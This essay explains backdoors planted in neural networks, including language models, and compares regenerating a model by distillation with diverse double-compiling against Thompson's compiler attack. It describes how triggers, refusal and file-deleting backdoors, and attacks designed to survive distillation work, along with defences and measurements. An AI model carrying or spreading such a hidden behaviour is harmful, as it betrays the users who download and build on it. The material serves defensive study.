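# Removing backdoors from neural networks by distilling them into a fresh model, compared with diverse double-compiling

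## Backdoors in neural networks and the idea of regenerating a model

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Regeneration is a proposed way to remove a backdoor by training a fresh network, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher, and then keeping only the student. The hope is that the student learns the teacher's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. A precedent in software security is diverse double-compiling (rebuilding a compiler from its source code with an independent compiler), which exposes the kind of compiler backdoor that Ken Thompson described in 1984.

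Backdoors are mainly a problem for people who use models they did not train. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, that an attacker can train a backdoored model in private and post it on a public platform such as Hugging Face, where others download it and build on it.

### A function with no source code

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to bring the outputs on example inputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes the weights individually or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what happens within networks, states that "we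 specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The nearest thing to source code is the training data plus the training program. Someone who downloads a model seldom has the data, and the backdoor may have come from that data.

The claim that weights are unreadable now needs a small caveat. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small networks directly, named the game that one had learned to play, and repaired another by editing 3.5% of its weights. From weights alone, it could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flatter its user), a task closer to finding a hidden behaviour. Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. It did local arithmetic on the weights accurately but seemed to infer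 what the outputs meant from datasets it remembered. When Ahmed renumbered one network's classes, all of Claude's interpretations of class pairs were wrong. A suspect language model has thousands of times as many weights as these classifiers, so reading weights is not yet a substitute for other defences.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than as its particular weights. Two networks with quite different weights can compute nearly the same function, so regenerating a model is conceivable. For a language model, the input is a text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

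### What a backdoor changes, and how to measure it

Let $f$ be the function that an honest model computes and $f^*$ the backdoored version. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, require two things of $f^*$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\right]\leq\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, $x^*$ is an input that carries the trigger, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The two functions agree on almost everything a user would type but disagree on the trigger. The definition is for functions that output 0 or 1. For a language model, "disagree" has to mean something like "give a noticeably different answer", because the training that plants a backdoor also slightly shifts the model's probabilities on unrelated inputs. These shifts matter a good deal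 because a student trained on ordinary inputs can also learn from them.

Most of what follows uses a simple example: a language model that answers ordinary requests but replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" whenever the request contains the string "tq". Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built teacher models with this backdoor in *Inherited or Learned?*. If one request in a million contains "tq", then $\varepsilon$ is about one in a million, and a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary requests has roughly a 1% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. Backdoors can also cause more harm than a refusal. In one of the poisoned coding models that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the word "Please" in a prompt can make the model output a command that deletes files.

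Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. For example, if a model backdoored to refuse requests containing "tq" refuses 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests with "tq" added and 10 of the same requests without it, its attack success rate is 95% and its false trigger rate is 1%. Real attacks reach similar rates. Li and colleagues measured 94.5% and 2.5% for a refusal backdoor in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unmodified model refused at most about 0.3% of the same requests, with or without the trigger.

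The second rate depends on which untriggered inputs one counts. Sumit and colleagues also tried control strings, such as "zx" and "qv", that look like the trigger "tq". One group of their teachers, built on Google's Gemma 3, refused 99.9% of requests with "tq", 14% of requests with a control string and 0.2% of untouched requests. Another group, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the trigger always at the end of the request, refused 99.5%, 99.0% and 0.3% of the same three kinds of request. These Qwen models learned a trigger closer to "any stray pair of letters at the end" than to the "tq" the attacker intended, which a false trigger rate measured only on untouched requests would not show.

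Sumit and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it begins with the planted sentence word for word. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal, because a student can inherit the habit of refusing but phrase it differently. An attack success rate of zero under the word-for-word count is therefore weaker evidence of a clean student than it looks.

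### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Hinton and colleagues developed it to transfer the knowledge of a large network, or of many networks averaged together, into a single network that takes little compute to run. The first step is to run the teacher on the chosen prompts and record its answers, or its probabilities for each next token. The prompts and recorded outputs make up the transfer data. The student then predicts an output for each prompt, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the teacher's. A loss function measures the difference, and its form depends on whether the teacher supplied answers or probabilities.

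In text distillation the student sees only the words. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this form for machine translation: the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on the translations as if a human had written them. Write $x$ for the prompt, $t_j$ for the $j$-th token of the teacher's answer, $t_{<j}$ for the tokens before it, and $p$ for the student's probability. The loss is the cross-entropy

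$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_j \log p(t_j\mid x,t_{<j})$$

which is small when the student gives high probability to the tokens that the teacher actually wrote.

In probability distillation, also called logit distillation, the student matches the teacher's probability $q$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, at every position. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{prob}}=\sum_j\sum_k q(k\mid x,t_{<j})\,\log\frac{q(k\mid x,t_{<j})}{p(k\mid x,t_{<j})}$$

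Kim and Rush write this loss as a cross-entropy against $q$. The two versions differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student identically. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, still treats these two forms as the main approaches to learning from a teacher's outputs.

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows the difference. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The table gives each model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. The last two columns show how much one training example pushes the student's score for each token, which is the target probability minus the student's current probability.

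| First token | Teacher | Student | Push from text, if the teacher wrote "Paris" | Push from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.14 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

With natural logarithms, the text loss is $-\log 0.60\approx 0.51$, and the teacher's 5% for "Sorry" plays no part in it. The KL divergence is

$$0.70\log\tfrac{0.70}{0.60}+0.25\log\tfrac{0.25}{0.39}+0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.01}\approx 0.108-0.111+0.080=0.077$$

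and here the least likely token supplies a term as large as the whole total. The two forms push the student's score for "Sorry" in opposite directions. A teacher that leans very slightly towards refusing, on a prompt with no trigger in it, passes the leaning on through its probabilities and hides it in a single written answer.

That contrast weakens if the teacher answers the same prompt many times. Out of twenty random answers, about fourteen would begin with "Paris", five with "The" and one with "Sorry", and the average push from those twenty texts equals the push from the probabilities. Randomly drawn text is therefore a noisy sample of the same information, but it can miss rare events entirely. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of one in a million, 3,000 answers will almost certainly not include it, while the probabilities still record it exactly.

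Even then, such a small probability hardly affects the student. Hinton and colleagues addressed this by raising the temperature $T$, a setting that takes each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=2$, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the unlikely token's weight nearly triples. In practice, people often combine the losses. Sumit and colleagues train their main student models with equal weight on text and on probabilities at temperature 2, whereas Mansurov and colleagues train on the two forms separately, using the same 3,000 prompts for both, which makes the comparison cleaner.

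The choice between text and probability distillation often depends on how much access one has to the teacher. Text distillation works with any model that answers questions, including one behind a company's website. Probability distillation needs the teacher's internal scores, which usually means having the weights. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) calls these the black-box and grey-box settings, and adds a white-box setting in which the student also copies the teacher's intermediate computations.

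### Three procedures under one name

"Distilling away a backdoor" can refer to any of three procedures, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A student can start from random weights. It then inherits nothing from an earlier model's weights, and everything it learns comes from the transfer data. This is feasible for a small image classifier. A language model trained this way would have to learn language from the teacher's answers, and a few thousand prompts are far too few for that.

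Most experiments with language models therefore start the student from a base model, a pretrained model that developers adapt with further training (fine-tuning). The teacher also comes from a base model, which may be the same as the student's or different. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 into a clean copy of Llama 2 and into a model from another company, Mistral. Starting from a base model saves a great deal of training, but the defender has to trust it. If its weights already contain a backdoor, the student has that backdoor before distillation begins.

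The remaining procedure trains the suspect model further. Wang and colleagues do this for masked diffusion language models, which fill in many blanked-out tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their method has to locate the trigger before cleaning can begin. It then continues training the compromised model, using a frozen copy of that model as the teacher on clean prompts. This may well remove a backdoor, but it is repair rather than regeneration, because training starts from the weights that hold the hidden behaviour. Regeneration covers only procedures that replace the suspect model with a different set of weights, random or pretrained.

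### The question, and three answers to it

The question is whether the student responds to the trigger when the person doing the distilling does not know it. In the running example, an experimenter who planted "tq" can add it to a set of requests and measure how often the student refuses. This rate suggests that the backdoor transferred only if it is higher than both the same student's refusal rate without "tq" and the refusal rate with "tq" of a student distilled from a clean teacher. A defender who does not know the string cannot make either comparison or remove the string from the prompts. The defender controls only the choice of prompts, the form of the teacher's answers and the student's starting weights.

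Both losses compare student and teacher only on the transfer data. If "tq" never occurs there, neither loss measures what the student does after it, and the student's behaviour on "tq" depends on how it generalises. A fresh student would probably treat "tq" as a typing error, but students can also learn a teacher's behaviour on inputs missing from the transfer data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. After they corrected the student's bias against the class it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set.

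One view is that regeneration removes the backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that distillation erases backdoors with artificial triggers because those triggers are absent from clean transfer data. Another view is that the backdoor can pass to the student when the attacker plans for distillation. De Muri and colleagues, for instance, compose the trigger from words that are common in the prompts a defender is likely to use. The third view comes from theoretical computer science, where Christiano and colleagues, among others, study what a defender can guarantee. Removal can be proved for functions with enough simple structure, but no such proof covers neural networks in general.

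## Thompson's compiler backdoor and how diverse double-compiling exposes it

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Someone who wants to know what a program does usually reads the source and assumes that the binary does the same. The backdoor that Ken Thompson described in 1984 makes this assumption false and leaves nothing in the source to find. Diverse double-compiling tests the assumption for the compiler itself.

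### How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler is itself a program, with its own source and binary, and developers often write it in the language it translates. The Unix C compiler, for example, was a C program. To build a new version, the maintainers compile its source with the previous version's binary. The first binary has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a compiler for another language, but every later one descends from an earlier binary.

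Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, described how an attacker could exploit this line of descent. The two US Air Force officers were looking for weaknesses in Multics, an early multi-user operating system. A backdoor that exists only in a program's binary can't be seen in the source, but recompiling the program removes it. Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker can make the backdoor last by putting it in the compiler, where it will survive "even a complete recompilation of the entire system". The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so the backdoor could also reinsert itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler.

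### Thompson's three stages

Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and explained it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credits the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could not identify more exactly; it was Karger and Schell's report.

Thompson's lecture builds the backdoor in steps, starting with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Thompson needed two facts about such programs: another program can write them, and they can include any amount of extra material, which they print along with the rest of their source.

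A compiler can do something that its source does not spell out, and a harmless example is how a C compiler handles `\n`. Inside a piece of text, these two characters stand for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source for this amounts to "on meeting `\n`, produce `\n`", without giving the newline character's numerical code. The binary that compiles this source already contains the number and puts it in the new binary it produces.

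Thompson shows how to add `\v`, for a vertical tab, in the same style. The existing binary would reject a source that used `\v`, so the programmer first writes the number 11, the code for a vertical tab, then compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and every later binary will still contain the number even though the source no longer does.

Thompson altered the compiler to recognise the source of `login`, the program that checks users' passwords, and compile it into a version that accepted a password he had chosen as well as the correct one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration, so Thompson added a second, based on the self-reproducing program, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the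 official compiler and removed the alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who used that binary to compile the clean compiler source got another corrupted compiler, and anyone who used either compiler on the clean source of `login` got a `login` that accepted Thompson's password.

The backdoor therefore has two triggers, the source of `login` and the source of the compiler. On any other input the compiler behaves normally, so a tester who compiles 10,000 other programs will find nothing wrong.

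Thompson tried the compiler out on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler, the computer scientist who developed the method, cites a 2021 message in which Thompson admits that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. The other group saw the growth and experimented until the self-reproduction broke, although accounts of the episode often say that nobody noticed. Thompson is not sure the group ever realised what was going on. A more careful attacker would avoid such a bug.

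### Why ordinary checks miss it

Recompiling the compiler from clean source does not remove the backdoor, because compiling that source triggers the corrupted compiler to insert the backdoor again. Many compiler projects routinely run a test in which a compiler compiles its own source, the result compiles the source again, and the two outputs have to match. A corrupted compiler passes this test because it reproduces itself exactly, including the backdoor.

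A defender could instead compile the same source with an unrelated compiler and compare the two binaries. They will differ even if both compilers are honest, since compilers choose different instructions. The defender wants to know whether the binaries behave alike, but no general procedure can determine that. If one existed, two programs could run it on themselves, then behave differently if it finds them equivalent and identically if it finds them different. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives this argument, which goes back to Fred Cohen's early work on computer viruses, as a reason to compare bits rather than behaviour. The difficulty is making the bits match when the compiler is honest.

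### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer suggested how to do this in a very short online post in 1998. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2005) developed the suggestion for compilers that compile themselves, named the technique and published the first demonstration.

Let $A$ be the suspect binary, $s$ the source code from which it supposedly came, and $T$ the binary of an independent compiler for the same language. Write $c(s,X)$ for the binary that results when compiler $X$ compiles $s$. The method has three steps:

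1. Compile the source with the independent compiler, which gives the first build, $B_1=c(s,T)$.
2. Compile the same source with the first build, which gives the second build, $B_2=c(s,B_1)$.
3. Compare $B_2$ with $A$, bit for bit.

Before any of this, Wheeler recommends checking that $A$ can reproduce itself, that is, that $c(s,A)=A$. If this control fails, the defender is probably missing some detail of how the supplier built $A$, such as a setting or library version, but a pass is not evidence that $A$ has no backdoor.

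The first build, $B_1$, almost never matches $A$, because $T$ generated its instructions. It should still behave as $A$ is supposed to, because both are translations of the same source. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers without backdoors will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. $B_1$ is like one of those binaries, except that it outputs a compiled program instead of the number 4.

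What $B_1$ produces when someone runs it on $s$ depends on how it behaves, and $s$ fixes that. An honest $A$ came from the same operation: a compiler that behaved as $s$ prescribes received $s$ as its input. So $B_2$ and $A$ are outputs of the same function on the same input, and if the function always gives the same output, they are identical. The second compilation replaces a question about behaviour, which no procedure can answer in general, with a comparison of two files. (A misprint in the 2005 paper implies that $B_1$ should match as well. Wheeler has since corrected it.)

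### A small example

Let $(p,g)$ stand for a binary that implements program $p$ in instruction style $g$. For example, one style might use a special instruction to add one to a number, while another uses ordinary addition. Suppose the compiler source $s$ specifies style $a$, so that an honest compiler built from $s$ turns any source $p$ into $(p,a)$. The independent compiler $T$ turns $p$ into $(p,t)$, where $t$ is the style $T$ uses.

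If the suspect is clean, then $A=(s,a)$. The steps give

$$B_1=c(s,T)=(s,t),\qquad B_2=c(s,B_1)=(s,a)=A$$

The first build is in the wrong style, but it carries out $s$, so whatever it compiles comes out in style $a$.

Now suppose the suspect carries Thompson's two alterations, written $h$, so that $A=(s+h,\,a)$. When $A$ compiles $s$, it produces $(s+h,\,a)$, a copy of itself, so it passes the self-reproduction check. The two builds are the same as before because neither build uses $A$. $B_2$ is therefore still $(s,a)$, which differs from $A$, so the comparison fails.

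The table adds three cases that show what the comparison can and cannot reveal. In the first, the independent compiler carries the same alterations. In the second, it carries a different set, $k$, that also reproduces itself. In the third, the compiler's published source is a malicious program, $m$.

| Suspect binary $A$ | Independent compiler | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,a)$, clean | Honest | $(s,t)$ | $(s,a)$ | Match |
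| $(s+h,a)$, corrupted | Honest | $(s,t)$ | $(s,a)$ | Mismatch, backdoor exposed |
| $(s+h,a)$, corrupted | Inserts the same $h$ | $(s+h,t)$ | $(s+h,a)$ | Match, backdoor missed |
| $(s,a)$, clean | Inserts a different $k$ | $(s+k,t)$ | $(s+k,a)$ | Mismatch, though $A$ is clean |
| $(m,a)$, true to a malicious source | Honest | $(m,t)$ | $(m,a)$ | Match |

### What the proof assumes

A supplier may build a new version of a compiler with the old one and ship the result, without having the new version compile itself. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation covers this case by letting the suspect compiler have a parent compiler with its own source, $s_P$. The first build then compiles $s_P$ instead of $s$, and the rest of the method stays the same. Wheeler wrote the assumptions in formal logic, and a theorem-proving program found the proofs, which a separate program checked.

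The main theorem states that if $B_2=A$, then $A$ does exactly what $s$ prescribes. Apart from definitions, it assumes that $T$ translates $s_P$ accurately and that a compiler that behaves as $s_P$ prescribes translates $s$ accurately. By the first assumption, $B_1$ behaves as $s_P$ prescribes. By the second, $B_1$ translates $s$ accurately, so $B_2$ does what $s$ prescribes, and so does $A$ if it consists of the same bits as $B_2$.

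Summaries of the method usually list determinism (the same input always gives the same output) among its conditions, but the main theorem does not use it. Determinism is a condition of another theorem, which states that an honestly built $A$ will always match. That theorem requires a compiler built from $s_P$ to give the same output every time it compiles $s$, on any machine. An honestly built compiler that made random choices could still fail the comparison, so a lack of determinism can cause false alarms but does not let a backdoor through. $T$ itself may be nondeterministic, provided that it translates $s_P$ accurately.

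The defender also needs the source code of the compiler and its parent compiler, and enough information to repeat the build. The programs that copy and compare the files must also be trustworthy. A corrupted operating system could return a clean file when someone reads the compiler, but run a different file when someone uses it. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the system down and read the disk from another machine.

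Although $T$ is usually called the "trusted compiler", it only needs to translate this one source correctly. It can be slow and full of bugs, and it can even insert backdoors into other programs. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching attack in $T$, which the defender chooses, possibly long after the attack. Wheeler suggests a compiler by different authors that shares no code with the suspect, or one older than the suspect and so unlikely to contain an attack on it. A defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

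John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. This seems to count against relying on independent authors. Wheeler replies that the result concerns accidental errors over a huge range of inputs, whereas diverse double-compiling uses only one pair of inputs, $s_P$ and $s$, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. His reply seems right for deliberate attacks, but the objection still partly applies to ordinary bugs. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could mistranslate the source in the same way and so produce a match.

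### Demonstrations

The 2005 test used tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and GCC, the standard compiler on Linux systems, as the independent one. The second build did not match. After much work, Wheeler traced the difference to two innocent faults in tcc. An error in how it converted small numbers made a tcc that had compiled itself use longer forms of some instructions than a tcc built with GCC. It also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but filled only 10, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler worked around both faults, the files were identical.

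Wheeler tested detection on two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted, that Goerigk had written to study Thompson's attack. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly, and each reproduced itself from the correct source. The second build from diverse double-compiling matched the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed code that looked for a login program, which a legitimate compiler has no reason to do.

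The largest test checked the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, with an Intel compiler as $T$. Attempts to reproduce the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, had failed because the project had not recorded enough about how it was built, so Wheeler built a fresh GCC to serve as the suspect. The first comparison still failed because GCC's build process copied one library from the first build into the second when, according to its documentation, it should have recompiled the library. After this was fixed, the results matched bit for bit. The test did not cover the assembler, the linker (which joins the compiled pieces of a program) or the operating system.

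Only the Lisp test shows the method catching an attack, and the experimenter knew in advance which compiler was corrupt. The other two tests check whether honest compilers pass, because if they failed too often, a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of an attack. The honest compilers did pass, but only after someone had tracked down every harmless cause of difference, which was extremely time-consuming for GCC.

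Others have since used diverse double-compiling. Wheeler mentions a 2018 thesis in which Yrjan Skrimstad demonstrated Thompson's attack in the programming language Go and detected it using three other compilers. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler welcomes this result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share a compiler family and many other components.

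### Reproducible builds

Fedora's GCC had a common problem. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings can produce the same bits, and most software used to fall short for trivial reasons. Binaries often contain the time of compilation, or lists whose order varies from run to run. Debian, another version of Linux, has a long-running project to make all its packages reproducible, and the developers of Tails, an operating system designed for privacy, publish instructions for checking their system image by rebuilding it.

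Reproducible builds catch many attacks. If someone tampers with a program after the source is written but before users receive the binary, as happened at the network-management company SolarWinds, an independent rebuild will not match the binary that users received. But if everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary, and comparing their results will not reveal the problem. Diverse double-compiling addresses this by changing the compiler, but it still needs reproducible builds for its final comparison.

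Some projects do not require a build to match the published binary bit for bit. They call it semantically equivalent if it differs only in ways that should not affect behaviour, such as dates or a few extra files. Wheeler recommends this test for assessing packages whose developers do not offer reproducible builds, assuming the original source was benign. Wheeler warns in the dissertation that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an attacker has planned for the check.

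### Detecting a mismatch and removing a backdoor

Diverse double-compiling detects a mismatch between a compiler's binary and its source, although people sometimes describe it as a way of cleaning a corrupted compiler. If the source contains no backdoor and $T$ has translated it correctly, the method also produces, as a by-product, a clean compiler $B_2$ that the defender can use.

In 1984, before Wheeler's work, Draper proposed removing the hidden code by compiling the compiler's source with a different compiler, then compiling it again with the result. The steps are nearly the same as Wheeler's, but without the final comparison. Wheeler objects that every user would have to do this before using a compiler, and that it only moves the trust from one compiler to another. If the replacement is corrupt, users are no better off and cannot find out. With the comparison, an attacker has to corrupt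 both compilers, and outsiders can check a binary after its release. Regenerating a neural network is closer to Draper's proposal than to Wheeler's, because the defender discards the suspect model and keeps the replacement.

A match does not show that a compiler is safe either. If an attacker has put malicious code in the source, both compilations carry it through to $B_2$, as the last row of the example shows. Wheeler gives a milder real case. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls, which collect usage data, to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally reveal such calls. A match lets reviewers ignore the binary, which saves them a lot of work, but they still have to read the source.

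They also have to read earlier versions of the source, not just the latest. An attacker can put malicious code into the source of one release and remove it from the next. If the supplier builds the clean-looking release with the corrupted one, the backdoor persists in the binaries. The safest course is to repeat the test on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

### Counterparts in distillation

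The method carries over to neural networks only in part. (The compilers that prepare trained networks to run on particular chips are ordinary programs, open to Thompson's attack like any others, but that is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights.)

Distillation differs from diverse double-compiling mainly in where the specification comes from. The second build, $c(s,c(s,T))$, does not use the suspect compiler $A$, which the defender needs only for the final comparison. In distillation, the student's specification is the suspect model's own answers, as if the only available source code were a description of the compiler's behaviour generated by the suspect compiler itself.

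The suspect model's original training data is the closer counterpart to source code. A defender who had that data could train a new model on it without a teacher, but a backdoor that came from the data would reappear, just as malicious code in a compiler's source reappears in $B_2$.

| Ingredient | In diverse double-compiling | Nearest counterpart in distillation | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
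| Source | Text that people wrote and can review | The transfer data | The suspect model produces the answers, and they cover only the chosen prompts |
| Independent compiler | A compiler that shares no code with the suspect | The training program and the student's starting weights, which may come from a different base model | A compiler translates a complete specification, while a student generalises from examples |
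| Determinism | The same source always gives the same bits | Repeatable training, with the same data order and random choices each time | Repeating the student's training reproduces the student, not the suspect model |
| Comparison | The second build against the suspect binary, bit for bit | The behaviour of student and suspect on test inputs | The weights differ even if both models are clean, and tests can miss an unknown trigger |

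## The view that regeneration removes the backdoor

The simplest reason to expect regeneration to work is that the student never sees the backdoored behaviour. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden chooses a trigger that ordinary users almost never type. The defender's prompts are ordinary too, so they don't contain the trigger and the teacher does not show its hidden behaviour. Nothing in training then pushes the student towards that behaviour. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, an early proposal for removing backdoors by distillation, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) gave the same reason, that clean data does not activate the backdoor.

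### The argument from rare triggers

If one request in a million contains "tq", as before, then Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions often used for distillation, has about a 5% chance of containing it at all. A single example would probably teach the student very little. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Carlini and Terzis that 300 poisoned images among 3 million were enough to plant a backdoor. That is a tiny share of the data, but still many more examples than the student would be likely to see in Alpaca.

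A more common trigger would not obviously help the attacker. If "tq" occurred in one request in a hundred, the student would train on about 500 refusals, but a defender who read the transfer data would see them too, and ordinary users would regularly get refusals.

The argument has a more exact form. Suppose that the honest and backdoored models disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. If the defender draws $N$ prompts at random, the probability that the two models agree on all of them is

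$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\geq 1-N\varepsilon$$

which is about 95% for one in a million and 52,000 prompts. When they do agree on all of them, the transfer data are exactly what the honest model would have produced. A student that trains on them from given starting weights, with the examples in a given order, ends up with the same weights whichever model was the teacher. It can therefore react to "tq" only as a student of the honest model would.

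Training data do not determine what a network does on inputs it has never seen, whether it was distilled from the honest model or the backdoored one. This alone is no reason to expect the backdoored model's student to have the attacker's planted refusal, since nobody would expect the honest model's student to acquire it by chance.

The weak point is the assumption that the two models agree exactly. Planting a backdoor also slightly shifts the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, and the student could learn something about the backdoor from those shifts, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about threes from examples of other digits. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a backdoor is transferred this way.

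### Early tests on image classifiers

In Yoshida and Fujino's method, the user of a suspect image classifier distils it into a new model using clean images. The images need no labels because the new model, the student, is trained on the outputs of the suspect one, the teacher. They report that the student performed as well as a clean model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, describes the aim of such methods as "knowledge filtering", in which only the teacher's knowledge of the ordinary task passes to the student.

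*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a well-known method that uses the suspect network itself as the student, instead of a fresh model. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of clean, labelled images and uses the copy as the teacher. The defender then trains the original network on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the copy's attention maps, which record where in an image each group of layers responds most strongly. With 5% of the clean training data, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% after fine-tuning alone.

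Neural Attention Distillation repairs the model rather than regenerating it, and later tests found it less dependable. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a backdoor can become much harder to remove if the attacker uses data augmentation, a common technique that trains the model on randomly altered copies of its images. One backdoor of this kind still succeeded 95.9% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation.

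Xu and colleagues' own method trains a clone from random weights. The clone has the same structure as the suspect network, so each internal unit, or neuron, has a counterpart whose activation it can copy. The cloning loss is

$$L_{\text{clone}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f^*_i(x)-f^c_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $f^*_i(x)$ and $f^c_i(x)$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in the suspect network and the clone on image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the neuron's usual spread. The importance weight $w_i(x)$ is high only if the image activates the neuron unusually strongly and the activation has a large effect on the classification. The clone also trains on the correct labels. Over nine attacks the average success rate fell to 8.5%, for a loss of about 2% in accuracy. The backdoor that had survived Neural Attention Distillation at 95.9% fell to 16.8%. Against a simple backdoor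 with a fixed patch as its trigger, ordinary fine-tuning worked just as well.

When Xu and colleagues gave every neuron equal weight, the backdoor's average success rate fell only to 36%. The clone had started from random weights and trained only on clean images, so on a simple reading of the argument from rare triggers, it should have had no backdoor. Their explanation is that faithful copying tends to reproduce the original weights, including the backdoor. Activations on clean images evidently contain information about the backdoor that the outputs may not, so the argument is much more reliable for a student that copies only outputs.

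Han and colleagues compared three starting points for student encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, which other people use to build classifiers. One student started from the suspect encoder, one from random weights, and one from random weights plus some warm-up training on clean images. The defender had 5% of the clean training data. The table shows averages over three classification tasks for one attack, BadEncoder.

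| Network | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect encoder, untreated | 99.2% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned copy, used as the teacher | 21.6% | 68.0% |
| Student started from the suspect encoder | 27.5% | 69.5% |
| Student started from random weights | 17.5% | 70.2% |
| Student started from random weights, with warm-up | 15.3% | 68.8% |

The student that started from fresh weights did better than the one that started from the suspect's weights, but fine-tuning the teacher had already removed most of the backdoor's effect before distillation began. The experiment is therefore a poor test of regeneration in the strict sense, where the suspect model itself is the teacher. The paper's summary reports a 27.51% success rate after distillation, but that figure is for the student that started from the suspect encoder, so it is weak evidence about fresh students.

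The 17.5% for random weights probably overstates how much of the backdoor remained. The measure counts every triggered image that a classifier puts in the attacker's chosen class, including images that belong there. With ten equally common classes, a classifier with no backdoor would therefore score about 10%. On STL10, which has ten classes of object, the student scored only slightly more, at 11.9%. Its score of 35% on photographs of house numbers is harder to explain this way.

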